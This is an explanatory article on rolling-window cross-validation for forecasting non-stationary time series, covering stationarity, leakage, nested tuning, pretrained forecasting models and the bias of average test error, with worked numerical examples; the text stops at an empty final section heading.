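# Rolling-window cross-validation for forecasting non-stationary series

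## Forecasts, their errors and series that change

Rolling-window cross-validation tests a forecasting method on past data. The forecaster fits the method to a fixed number of recent observations, forecasts the next stretch of the series, compares the forecasts with what happened, then moves the window forward and repeats the process. The average error over these trials estimates the deployment error, which is the expected error of forecasts made after the data end. Almost any sensible test gives a usable estimate if the future behaves like the past. Estimation is harder when the process behind the series changes, because some of the past data are then a poor guide to the future and the forecaster rarely knows which.

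### Forecasts and their errors

A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales. T is the number of observations, and yₜ is the value at time t. The forecast origin is the last time point whose data the forecaster may use. From origin t, the forecast for h steps ahead is ŷₜ₊ₕ. The test horizon H is the number of steps ahead that the forecaster predicts and scores from one origin. Training data are the observations the forecaster uses to fit the model, and test data are those held back for scoring.

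Suppose the shop sells 100, 104, 103 and 108 units in four successive months, and the forecaster needs the next two. The origin is month 4 and H is 2. The simplest method, the naive forecast, repeats the last value and gives 108 for both months. The shop then sells 110 and 115. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the errors are 2 and 7. Their average absolute size, the mean absolute error, is 4.5. The mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, is (2² + 7²)/2 = 26.5. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the error of 7 contributes about twelve times as much to the MSFE as the error of 2. The choice of error measure also affects which forecast is best, since the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error.

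Errors on the training data are called residuals. The teaching slides *Forecasting in R* also distinguish them from forecast errors because residuals are for one step ahead, while forecasts may be for many steps. A model with small residuals can still forecast badly. A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients, so it can pass exactly through the shop's four training values, leaving residuals of zero. Extended to months 5 and 6, however, the curve gives 130 and 180, and its MSFE is 2,312.5. This is overfitting, which means fitting chance variation in the training data as if it were a pattern. Residuals don't reveal overfitting, so forecasters test on data that they did not use for fitting.

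*Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (Makridakis, 1995) surveyed business and economic series and found that a model's fit to past data was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of its later forecasts. The correlation was around 0.2 for the first three steps ahead, near 0.1 by the fifth and zero by the twelfth. A correlation of 0.2 means that fit accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy. Makridakis attributed the weak correlation to patterns and relations that changed after the fitting, but overfitting could also produce it. He also reported that 17% of outcomes fell outside the models' 95% intervals one step ahead, and 26% six steps ahead. These misses look more like the result of change, but intervals that ignore uncertainty about a model's coefficients are too narrow even when nothing changes.

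### What it means for a series to change

The textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* points out that a forecaster has to assume something stays constant over time, because otherwise the past carries no information about the future. The usual assumption is stationarity. OTexts' *ARIMA models* defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the strict definition, which requires the joint probability distribution of any run of consecutive values to stay the same when the run is shifted along the series. The joint distribution covers the relations between neighbouring values as well as their average and spread.

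The most familiar form of non-stationarity is a changing mean. A trend line that Makridakis fitted to yearly temperatures in Paris from 1851 to 1992 rises by about 0.016 degrees a year. Separate trend lines rise by 0.005 degrees a year for the years to 1920 and by 0.028 for the years from 1921. Over 25 years, the difference between the whole-record slope and the recent one is 0.3 degrees. Seasonality also changes the mean, but in a pattern that repeats at fixed intervals.

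The variance of a series can change while its mean stays the same. For example, if the daily change in a price averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one year and 2 in the next, the best forecast of the change is zero in both years, but its MSFE rises from 1 to 4. Testing on the first year would identify the right forecast for the second but greatly underestimate its error.

A change in the relation between past and future values is harder to see on a plot. In a first-order autoregression, yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, the series is regressed on its own previous value, and εₜ is white noise (unpredictable shocks with mean zero and, here, variance 1). If φ is 0.8 in the first half of the data and −0.8 in the second, both halves have mean zero and variance 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.78, apart from a short transition. But after a value of 5, the right forecast is 4 in the first half and −4 in the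 second.

Any of these properties can change gradually (drift) or suddenly and lastingly (a break). Makridakis's example of a break is the price of oil, which more than doubled in 1973 when OPEC, a cartel of producing countries, restricted supply. The price rose from $3.4 a barrel in 1972 to $31.8 in 1981, and no one could have predicted from earlier prices that the cartel would hold together. By 1994 the inflation-adjusted price was back to about its 1973 level, so whether a change counts as lasting depends somewhat on the period considered.

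Some series have recurring regimes, where the process moves back and forth between states. For example, demand might sit near 10 or 20 units a month, with a 5% chance each month of switching between the two levels. A twelve-month stretch has a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of containing only one level, and a forecaster with only that year of data would mistake the next switch for a break. Over the long run, however, the series is stationary, because the odds of switching never change. OTexts also classes the Canadian lynx trade as stationary, because the population booms and collapses at irregular intervals, so the date alone does not predict the peaks. Old data from such a series can become relevant again.

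It is often impossible to tell these cases apart in a short record. Makridakis plotted inflation-adjusted copper prices over four spans, each longer than the last. Prices appeared to fall in the shortest, hold steady in the next, rise in the third, and fall over the full record from 1800. He concluded that only a series much longer than its longest cycle reveals the process behind it. The use of a rolling training window, which drops its oldest observations as the origin advances, rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that the recent past resembles the near future more closely than the distant past does. Either view can be right, depending on the series.

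### What a transformation can remove

Forecasters can remove some non-stationarity before fitting a model. For monthly sales with a stable seasonal pattern, they can subtract the value from the same month a year earlier and model the difference, yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂. Taking logarithms helps when the swings grow with the level of the series. A 10% rise adds 10 units at a level of 100 and 100 units at a level of 1,000, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm in both cases.

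A random walk, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, is as easy to make stationary as a seasonal series, although it looks much harder. It does not return to any fixed level, and it shows long apparent trends and abrupt turns. Makridakis simulated ten random walks and found one that closely resembled the cycles in copper prices. Yet the change from one observation to the next is εₜ, which is stationary. OTexts demonstrates this on Google's 2015 share price with the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that a series is stationary. The test rejects stationarity for the price (p ≤ 0.01) but not for the daily changes (p ≥ 0.1).

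The forecaster then predicts the change and adds it to the last known value. For a pure random walk, the predicted change is zero, so the naive forecast is the best available. Hewamalage and colleagues show that without differencing, autoregressive machine-learning models fitted to a rising series can fail to forecast much beyond the range of their training data. Differencing more times than necessary also does harm because it creates correlations that the original series did not have.

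None of this helps with the autoregression whose φ flipped from 0.8 to −0.8. Differencing makes that series look worse, because the changes have a variance of about 1.1 in the first half and 10 in the second. To undo the flip, forecasters would need to know when it happened and the new φ, which is what they are trying to estimate. The choice of training data matters most for this kind of change, because data from before the flip can make forecasts worse. In the second half, a one-step forecast with the correct φ has an MSFE of 1. Fitting on equal amounts of data from both halves gives a φ near zero and an MSFE of about 2.8, and keeping the old φ gives about 8.1.

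### Why ordinary cross-validation does not fit

Outside forecasting, the standard way to test on unseen data is k-fold cross-validation, which *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, traces to work by Stone in 1974. The analyst divides the observations at random into k groups, fits the model on all but one group, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. With 100 observations and k = 5, each fit uses 80 observations and each test uses the other 20. The method is attractive when data are scarce because every observation is used for fitting and is also scored once.

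Random assignment makes sense if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any other order. To justify this, analysts usually assume that the observations are independent (none carries information about another) and identically distributed (all come from the same distribution). Patients sampled separately from one population roughly meet both assumptions. Time series generally violate the first and, if they are non-stationary, the second as well. Stationarity alone does not make observations exchangeable, as the documentation of the forecasting software Yohou explains with an autoregression like the one above. With φ fixed at 0.8, the series is stationary, but each value depends on the one before.

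When observations are dependent, a random split leaks information about the test data into the training data. In a random five-fold split of 100 observations, a test point away from the ends has about a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Often both are there, and the task becomes interpolation, which is easier than forecasting. For a random walk with steps of variance 1, predicting a point as the average of its two neighbours gives an expected squared error of 0.5. A forecaster has only the earlier neighbour, which gives an expected squared error of 1. For a method that can use both neighbours, the random split would therefore produce an error estimate half as large as the true forecasting error.

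The second assumption fails when the series changes. Suppose a break occurs after observation 80 of 100. Each shuffled training set contains, on average, 16 of the 20 observations from after the break, but a forecaster at observation 80 would have had none. The average error is therefore almost no guide to how well the method handles a change when it arrives. Random selection also leaves gaps in the training data, which may cause problems for methods such as exponential smoothing that update a running average one observation at a time.

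Hewamalage and colleagues point to theory and experiments in which k-fold cross-validation still works for purely autoregressive models, provided that the model captures the dependence well enough to leave uncorrelated errors. This condition addresses dependence but not changes in the distribution.

### Testing from successive origins

A single split is an easy way to keep the time order. The forecaster trains on the earlier part of the series and tests once on the end. But one origin yields only one forecast at each number of steps ahead, and the result may reflect whatever happened in that stretch. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a shift in level there can make a poor model score better than a superior one. Forecasting from many origins addresses this problem.

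Armstrong and Grohman (1972) were among the first to describe such a test in detail, in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*. They compared three ways of predicting US air travel: an econometric model (a regression on causes such as price and income), a simple extrapolation, and the judgement of experts at the Federal Aviation Administration. With 1962 as the origin, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until the origin reached 1967. This gave 21 forecasts per method (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). The average absolute error was 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the extrapolation and 28.1% for the experts.

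The extrapolation already used a rolling window. It projected the growth rate of the latest ten years, 1952 to 1962 for the first origin and 1953 to 1963 for the second, while the econometric model kept the same coefficients throughout. The evidence is also limited, since six of the twenty-one forecasts are for 1968 and only one reaches six years ahead. Armstrong and Grohman built their model after the forecast period had ended. They acknowledged this, but thought it unlikely that later knowledge had seriously contaminated the subjective parts of the work.

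Makridakis's *Sliding simulation* (1990) runs several forecasting methods in parallel and chooses among them by their accuracy on data outside the fitting sample. It chooses separately for each number of steps ahead, so one method may supply next month's forecast and another next year's. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982, the approach beat the competition's best method by a wide margin.

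By then researchers were running out-of-sample tests in many different ways, often without saying exactly how, which made their results hard to replicate or compare. Tashman (2000) classified the choices. The origin can be fixed or rolling, and the training window can grow from a fixed starting point or roll forward at a constant length. At each new origin the forecaster can recalibrate the model by re-estimating its coefficients, or only update it by applying the old coefficients to the new data. In these terms, Armstrong and Grohman recalibrated their extrapolation and only updated their econometric model. For individual series Tashman recommended rolling origins, recalibration and multiple test periods, and he found that few forecasting programs implemented such tests adequately.

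The terms still cause confusion because a rolling origin does not imply a rolling window. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) describes rolling-origin evaluation as the most widely accepted method. The paper allows either a rolling or an expanding window within this method and recommends an expanding window for short series, where every old observation is needed.

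## The rolling-window procedure step by step

Before running a rolling-window test, the forecaster chooses four numbers. These are the training length w, the test horizon H, the stride s (the number of time steps between one origin and the next) and the gap g (the number of observations left out between training window and test window). The gap is usually zero, though some multi-step targets need one. The procedure is then:

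1. Fit the method on the w observations up to the origin t, which are observations t − w + 1 to t.
2. Skip g observations and forecast the next H, which are observations t + g + 1 to t + g + H.
3. Score the forecasts and store the errors, labelled by origin and by number of steps ahead.
4. Move the origin forward by s and repeat, stopping when the test window would run past the end of the data.
5. Average over all K test windows. For squared errors, MSFE = (1/KH) Σₖ Σₕ eₖₕ², where eₖₕ is the error on the h-th observation of test window k.

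The labels in step 3 matter because the average can hide large differences between test windows. Häußer (2026), in *Fixed window approach*, runs the procedure on hourly electricity prices, with 2,400 hours of training data and test windows of 24 hours. For German prices, one simple method has a mean absolute error of 2.53 euros per megawatt-hour in the fourth test window and 11.5 in the ninth. With only the average, the forecaster would have no reason to check whether the larger error came from one unusual day or the start of a change in the series.

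### Counting the test windows

The first fold uses w + g + H observations, and each further fold needs s more. The number of test windows is therefore

K = floor((T − w − g − H)/s) + 1,

where floor means rounding down. Suppose a shop has T = 1,000 days of sales, trains on w = 365 and forecasts H = 28 days with no gap. After the first fold, 607 days remain. A stride of 28 fits into them 21 times, which gives 22 test windows. A stride of 1 gives 608, but these overlap so heavily that they carry much less information than 608 separate tests would.

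With a stride of 28, the starting point also affects which days are tested. If the first training window begins on day 1, the 22nd test window covers days 954 to 981, and the last 19 days go untested. In a drifting series those days are probably the most like the future, and a break on day 985 would not affect the results. The forecaster avoids this by placing the last origin at T − g − H, here day 972, and stepping back 28 days at a time to day 384. The 22 test windows then cover days 385 to 1,000, and the 19 spare days fall at the beginning. In general, the k-th origin is T − g − H − (K − k)s.

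Häußer's software counts from the start. In this case it makes no difference, because the two years of prices contain 17,544 hours and divide exactly into 631 test windows. To save computing time, however, the demonstration keeps only the first 50, so testing stops on 30 May 2019 although the data run to the end of 2020. That is harmless in a software guide. A forecaster who copied the shortcut would learn nothing about the latest nineteen months, and would do better to lengthen the stride or drop the earliest folds. (The software also asks how many observations to skip between origins, so a stride of 24 requires a setting of 23.)

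### Variants

An expanding window keeps the first observation in every training set. Malenica, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Online Machine Learning*, define both schemes formally and illustrate them with w = 15, H = 10, s = 10 and g = 5. Three folds then take 50 observations:

| Fold | Rolling training window | Expanding training window | Gap | Test window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
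| 1 | 1–15 | 1–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 |
| 2 | 11–25 | 1–25 | 26–30 | 31–40 |
| 3 | 21–35 | 1–35 | 36–40 | 41–50 |

The formula for K holds for both rolling and expanding windows, with w as the length of the first training window in the expanding case. Malenica and colleagues suggest the rolling version for drift that is hard to model explicitly and for data streams too large to store. They also point out that the window can be part of the forecasting method instead of the test. A forecaster can run an expanding-window test and include a candidate method that uses only the latest w observations. At the same forecast origins, this method's errors are the same as in a rolling-window test, and the forecaster can compare it directly with methods that use the whole past.

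Another variant scores each forecast on all the later data, as Armstrong and Grohman did with air travel. The test horizon then shrinks as the origin advances, so the average error combines forecasts over very different horizons. In the shop example with a stride of 1, there would be 635 origins and 201,930 errors, with an average horizon of 212 days. The average error would be of little use to someone who orders stock for the next 28 days.

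Svetunkov describes a milder version for short series. With 25 observations and H = 3, the eight origins from 15 to 22 all allow full three-step forecasts. Using origins 17 to 24 instead gives the first model two more training observations, but the data end before the last two test windows are complete. This leaves eight errors at one step ahead, seven at two steps and six at three, so the scores for different steps no longer come from the same set of origins.

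A long training window also delays the first test, which is a problem when the series is short. Hewamalage and colleagues mention a window that expands at first and then rolls. At origin t, the training data start at observation 1 or at t − w + 1, whichever is later. If the shop accepts a minimum of 180 training days, it can add seven origins before day 384, the earliest at day 188. In these extra folds, the method trains on 188 to 356 days of data, so poor scores may only reflect the shorter training period.

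With many series, the forecaster can split the data by series as well as by time. This applies to global models, where one model is trained on a whole collection of series, such as the sales of all the products in a shop. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) trained global models on the history of some series and tested them on the later values of others, using 11 datasets and 10 neural network designs. In their final test, 30% of the series were new to the models. Splitting by both series and time helped choose better models for this task, but splitting by time alone gave slightly closer estimates of the error.

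### Refitting a model or feeding it new data

Step 1 of the procedure refits the method at every origin, which Tashman calls recalibration. The alternative, updating, takes less computation and keeps the old coefficients. In the earlier autoregression, with φ estimated at 0.8, a new value of 3 after a 5 lowers the updated forecast from 4 to 2.4, but φ stays at 0.8. If the true φ then flips to −0.8, an updated model keeps forecasting the wrong sign indefinitely. A model refitted on a rolling window recovers gradually, and after w new observations its training data contains nothing from the old regime.

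Hewamalage and colleagues report that forecasters usually refit traditional statistical models at each origin, while users of machine learning mostly feed in new data and retrain only occasionally. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how retraining less often affects accuracy. He tested ten global models on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, retraining them anywhere from every week to not at all during the test year. For every model except CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, point accuracy fell by less than 5% even without retraining, and on the weekly data it often improved. Prediction intervals were more sensitive, and for the daily series they got worse as retraining became less frequent.

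Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand, without significant drift, in both datasets, so it is weak evidence about series that do change. Global models may also be a favourable case, because *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* reports that they tolerate infrequent retraining better than local models do. It also reports that periodic retraining can cut computing costs by up to 75%. The test should follow the retraining schedule the forecaster intends to use. A test with daily refitting gives the wrong error estimate for a model that the shop will retrain once a year, and the mistake is largest when the series drifts.

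### What each training window has to redo

Fitting includes every step that learns from the data, such as scaling, filling in missing values and choosing predictors. If the forecaster does any of these steps on the whole series, later observations influence forecasts that are supposed to precede them.

Scaling can leak information about a future break into the training data. Suppose sales average 100 a day for 800 days and then jump to 200 for the last 200 days. Over the whole series, the mean is 120 and, ignoring day-to-day variation, the standard deviation is 40. The forecast origin is day 800, and the method pulls its forecasts halfway towards zero on the scaled data, as some regularised models roughly do. If scaling uses only the training window, past sales average zero and the forecast is 100. If it uses the whole series, past sales sit at −0.5 and the forecast is −0.25, which converts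 back to 110. The MSFE after the jump is then 8,100 instead of 10,000, so the test understates the error caused by the break by 19%. At an origin on day 700, the same leak makes the forecast worse, raising it to 110 while sales stay at 100.

Differencing is safer than smoothing because it uses no future values, but the decision to difference, for instance after a KPSS test, should be based only on the training window. A centred seven-day average for day 365 uses days 366 to 368, which are in the test window. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that decomposing a series into trend and seasonal parts before splitting it causes the same problem.

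Choosing predictors using the full data can make a model with no skill appear to have some. Among 100 candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome, the strongest correlation with the outcome over 100 observations will typically be about 0.27. If those observations include the test windows, part of this accidental correlation will also appear in the test results.

### Tuning inside the training window

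Most methods have settings that fitting does not determine, such as the number of past values in an autoregression. Forecasters tune a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If they use the test windows for this, the resulting score is too optimistic, because the chosen value did well partly by luck in those windows. Nested tuning avoids this by choosing the value inside each training window.

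As an example, a series has ten observations, 10, 14, 10, 14, 11, 13, 20, 22, 21 and 23, with w = 6, H = 2, s = 2 and no gap. The forecaster compares two methods, repeating the last value and repeating the average of the last four. In each training window, the forecaster fits both methods on the first four observations and scores them on the remaining two. The forecaster then refits the better-scoring method on all six and uses it to forecast the test window.

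| Training window | Inner MSFE, last value | Inner MSFE, average of four | Choice | Test window | Test MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 5 | 1 | Average of four | 7–8 | 82 |
| 3–8 | 65 | 82 | Last value | 9–10 | 1 |

The nested estimate is the average of the two test scores, 41.5. A forecaster who skipped the inner step and compared the candidates on the test windows would find an MSFE of 33 for the last value and 56.6 for the average of four, and would report 33. But at observation 6 the inner step selected the average, and nobody could have known that the level was about to jump. The 41.5 includes the extra error from that wrong choice because it estimates the error of the whole routine that the forecaster will use, choosing and then forecasting. To forecast beyond observation 10, the forecaster repeats the routine on observations 5 to 10, selects the last value again and predicts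 23.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, describes the general procedure. In outer fold k, the forecaster selects the setting λₖ with the lowest average inner error, refits the complete pipeline with λₖ on the outer training data and scores it on the outer test data. The selected setting may differ between folds, and the reported error is calculated only from the outer predictions. For the inner step, Cerqueira and colleagues use the most recent part of the training data as a single validation set, as in the example.

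With 22 test windows and 20 candidate settings, one inner split requires 22 × (20 + 1) = 462 fits, and five inner origins require 2,222. To limit computation, *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) re-estimates its models only every 12 months within the inner test, which uses an expanding window. Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, reduce computation in the outer test instead. They forecast US Treasury yields with w = 1,044 business days, H = 15 and s = 5, and refit the model at every origin, but tune it only on the first training window of each block of several years. In the first block, settings chosen on data up to February 1981 are still in use in February 1986. This leaks no future data, although the settings may be out of date by the end of a block.

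### Data that were not yet available

A dataset downloaded today can contain values that no one had at the forecast origin. Official statistics often appear weeks after the period they describe, and statistical agencies revise many of them later. Singh and colleagues recount Hoogteijling's 2020 criticism that an earlier study of bond returns used macroeconomic figures as if they were available at once, when figures for April, for example, may not come out until two months later.

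To handle late data, the forecaster records when each value was published and uses only those published by the forecast origin. For revised data, the forecaster needs an archive of past releases to recover the figures available at that time. If an agency first reported growth of 1% and later corrected it to 2%, a test that gives the model the 2% figure measures its accuracy with better inputs than it will have in use. The forecast can reasonably be scored against the revised figure if that is what it is meant to predict.

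Hewamalage and colleagues describe a next-day forecasting model that uses summary statistics of the whole current day, so it cannot run before midnight. Users who work from nine to five therefore receive the forecast on the day it was supposed to predict. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn about training global models on series that end on different dates, because the training data from one series may include a worldwide shock that falls in another's test window.

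### Pretrained models and their context

Time-series foundation models, such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, are neural networks pretrained on large collections of series. Forecasters often use them zero-shot, which *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines as conditioning on the observed history of a new series without re-estimating the model's parameters. Step 1 of a rolling-window test then involves no fitting. At each origin, the forecaster gives the fixed model the latest C observations, called the context, and the model forecasts from them.

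The context length C is easy to confuse with the training length w because both measure how far back the data go, but models with the same context length can have different training data. In the *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025), the pretrained models and a conventional method, AutoARIMA, receive the same 512 or 1,024 points. AutoARIMA selects and fits a model on these points, so they are its training window, while the pretrained models process them with parameters learned from other data. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) gives every model a context of 512 points, but its conventional neural networks also train on each share's data from 2014 to 2024.

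The difference matters when a series changes. Shortening w removes old observations from everything the model has learned about the series, while shortening C removes them only from the input and leaves the parameters reflecting whatever patterns were common in pretraining.

Longer contexts often help, up to a point. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, varied C in a rolling test on vehicle counts recorded every second. The percentage error of TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 seconds of context to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460. They suggest that too much history adds noise. But by the formula for K, their 7,478 observations give 121 test windows at the shortest context and only 83 at the longest, so the small rise may have another cause. On hourly electricity demand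 in Poland, the error of Chronos-2 fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of context to 4.4% with 624. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found gains up to 480 steps and advises staying within the maximum context used in the model's pretraining, which was 512.

### Leakage through pretraining

A pretrained model has two cutoff dates, one for the context and one for the training data. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. The context ends at the forecast origin, but the model's parameters were fitted to data from after it. A rolling window does not prevent this because it controls only the context.

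Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series, from indirect leakage, where it included related series from the same period. Direct leakage is hard to rule out. They traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of the models. For indirect leakage, they cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid. The model never trained on metro ridership, but training on bus, road and train ridership from the metro's test period cut its mean absolute error on the metro by 43%, from 439 to 248.

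Madrid is an extreme case because nearly all the training series there moved closely with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a test with a smaller share of related series, forecasting the S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. Only seven of the 484 training series were other stock indices. Extending those seven through 2020 reduced the average error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190, and made almost no difference afterwards.

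Other measurements are smaller or even in the opposite direction. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges whose records were in Chronos's training files with neighbouring gauges whose records were not. The gauges in the files were slightly harder to forecast. After an adjustment for difficulty, any advantage from inclusion was below about 5 to 6% of the model's loss, though the comparison could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. They also added exact copies of series to further training, and a small Chronos model needed about 20 exposures before it forecast them noticeably better. The original pretraining had presented each day of the rain records only about once.

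Chen and colleagues tested models that have a separate version for each year-end, trained only on data up to that date. For US share returns, versions trained past the forecast origin had a higher MSFE than the version that stopped at the origin in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon, apparently because patterns from later years were a poor guide to earlier ones. With training data from markets worldwide, the median effect of training past the origin was a slight improvement. Leakage can therefore distort a test in either direction, and a poor score does not show that a test is free of it. Singh and colleagues tested TimeGPT, a pretrained model that may have trained on the Treasury yields in their test. They take its failure to beat the econometric models as a sign that leakage is not a problem, but a model can benefit from leaked data and still fail to beat them.

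Meyer and colleagues propose a strict rule that every test observation must come after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This leaves fewer test windows. If pretraining ended on day 800 of the shop's 1,000 days, only seven of the 22 origins qualify, those from day 804 onwards. The context may still include observations from before day 800, since they would be available in real use too. Comparing the seven later scores with the fifteen earlier ones does not measure the leakage, because the series may have become easier or harder to forecast. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall recorded after the release of Chronos was easier to forecast, by about twice the difference between their two groups of gauges.

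Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters, so it does not remove the leak even if it uses only data up to the origin. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes how to avoid the leak by starting from random parameters and training only on data available at each origin. This fully restores step 1 of the procedure but requires training a large model many times. The yearly versions used by Chen and colleagues are a compromise, with one training run for each year of origins.

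## What the average test error measures

A rolling-window test averages the forecast error over K test windows. *Greykite* (2022), a description of LinkedIn's forecasting software, calls this average "a reliable estimate of the future forecast error". Whether that holds for a changing series depends on what has changed and how closely the tests resemble the way the forecaster will use the method.

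### The target and the estimate

Nobody can know at time T how large the next forecast error will be, so the usual fallback is to ask how large it will be on average, as Clark and McCracken (2010) describe in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*. Let D(t, n) be the expected MSFE of forecasts from origin t when the method trains on the n observations up to t. If the deployed model trains on m observations, the deployment error is D(T, m).

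This expectation averages over chance variation in both the training data and the outcomes. It therefore describes the method rather than the particular coefficients fitted at time T, which may be better or worse than usual. Ordinary cross-validation has the same limitation even when the data's distribution doesn't change. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error, given the values of the predictors. The estimate is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models fitted to other samples.

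The test produces A, the average of K measured errors. Their expected values are D(t₁, w) to D(t_K, w), and D̄ is the mean of those expected values. The difference between the estimate and the target then splits into three parts:

A − D(T, m) = [A − D̄] + [D̄ − D(T, w)] + [D(T, w) − D(T, m)].

From left to right, the brackets contain the noise from having few tests, the change in the process since the tests, and the effect of training the deployed model on a different amount of data. These terms can have opposite signs, so the average test error can be close to the deployment error by luck.

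### When the process has changed since the tests

Suppose the expected MSFE is 1 in the first eight of ten test windows and 4 in the last two, because sales have become more erratic. The average is (8 × 1 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.6. If the new volatility lasts, the expected MSFE in the next window will be 4. A forecaster who relies on the average will assume that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 2. If the errors are normally distributed, the forecaster's 95% interval will contain about 78% of outcomes.

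Averaging only the last two windows removes this bias but adds noise. If each window supplies a single, independent error, the two-window average has a standard deviation of 4, so its root-mean-square distance from the target is also 4, compared with about 2.6 for the ten-window average. With 28 independent errors per window, the distance is 0.8 for the two-window average and 2.4 for the ten-window average, making the two-window average clearly better. How much weight old results should get therefore depends partly on how much data each window contains.

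Change affects the error both by making the series harder or easier to predict and by making the fitted model out of date. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, derives an approximation that separates the two for a first-order autoregression with a drifting φ. Without a small term for the curvature of the drift, the share of variance that the model explains is

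R² ≈ φ_test² − (φ_test − φ_train)² − (1 − φ_train²)/n,

where φ_train is the value in the middle of the training window. The leading term is the share that a forecaster with the correct φ would explain. The squared difference is the penalty for using an old φ, and the final term is the cost of estimating φ from n observations.

With n = 100 and φ fixed at 0.8, R² is about 0.64. If φ falls to 0.7 by the time of the test, R² drops to about 0.48. Only 0.01 of that loss comes from the outdated coefficient, so refitting would recover very little. The rest comes from the series becoming less predictable, which cannot be detected in test windows from before the fall.

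### When the deployed model trains on a different amount of data

A fixed window removes the difference in training length if the forecaster also fits the deployed model to the latest w observations. Baranovski (2026) uses this setup in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*. Each fold trains on an earlier stretch of w observations, and the forecaster then refits the selected model to the most recent w. In the notation above, m = w and the last bracket is zero.

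Many forecasters instead test on w observations and then, reluctant to waste data, fit the final model on everything. The fixed window then creates a difference. Consider a regression on p independent, normally distributed predictors, with noise of variance 1 and no change over time. Its expected squared error is 1 + p/(n − p − 1). A smaller model uses only two of the 20 predictors, and leaving out the other 18 raises its noise variance to 1.3. With T = 500, H = 50 and s = 50, the expected results are:

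| | 2 predictors | 20 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling test, w = 50 | 1.36 | 1.69 |
| Expanding test, 50 to 450 observations | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| Deployed on the latest 50 | 1.36 | 1.69 |
| Deployed on all 500 | 1.31 | 1.04 |

The rolling test correctly measures the error of a model that will be trained on 50 observations when deployed. If the deployed model will be trained on all 500, the test overstates the larger model's error by 62% and makes the smaller model look better when it is actually worse.

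The same reversal occurs with real data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, compared five statistical and five machine-learning methods on 90 series of 1,000 observations. They started with 18 training observations and added one at a time. For one-step forecasts, the statistical methods ranked better on short training sets and the machine-learning methods on long ones. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods only roughly matched the statistical ones on long training sets. Because the training set grew as the origin advanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of any change in the series. It seems unlikely, though, that 90 series from many fields all changed in a way that favoured machine learning.

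More training data can also make the deployed model worse than the tested one. In the earlier example, sales jump from 100 to 200 a day after day 800. A method that forecasts the average of its training data predicts 200 when tested with w = 100 from day 900 onwards, and has almost no error apart from daily variation. When trained on all 1,000 days for deployment, it predicts 120, and its squared error is about 6,400.

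An expanding window does not solve the problem, because its average combines the errors of models trained on very different amounts of data. In the shop example with 22 test windows, the training set grows from 384 to 972 days. In the regression, the expanding test selects the right model to train on all 500 observations and deploy, but it overstates that model's error by 12% because the early folds have little training data. Hewamalage and colleagues report that expanding-window tests tend to overestimate the error, and *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proposes giving later folds more weight because their models are closer to the final one. Both points assume that more data improves the model. If old data make the model worse, the later folds may have larger errors and the average may be too low.

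### When the tests are few and noisy

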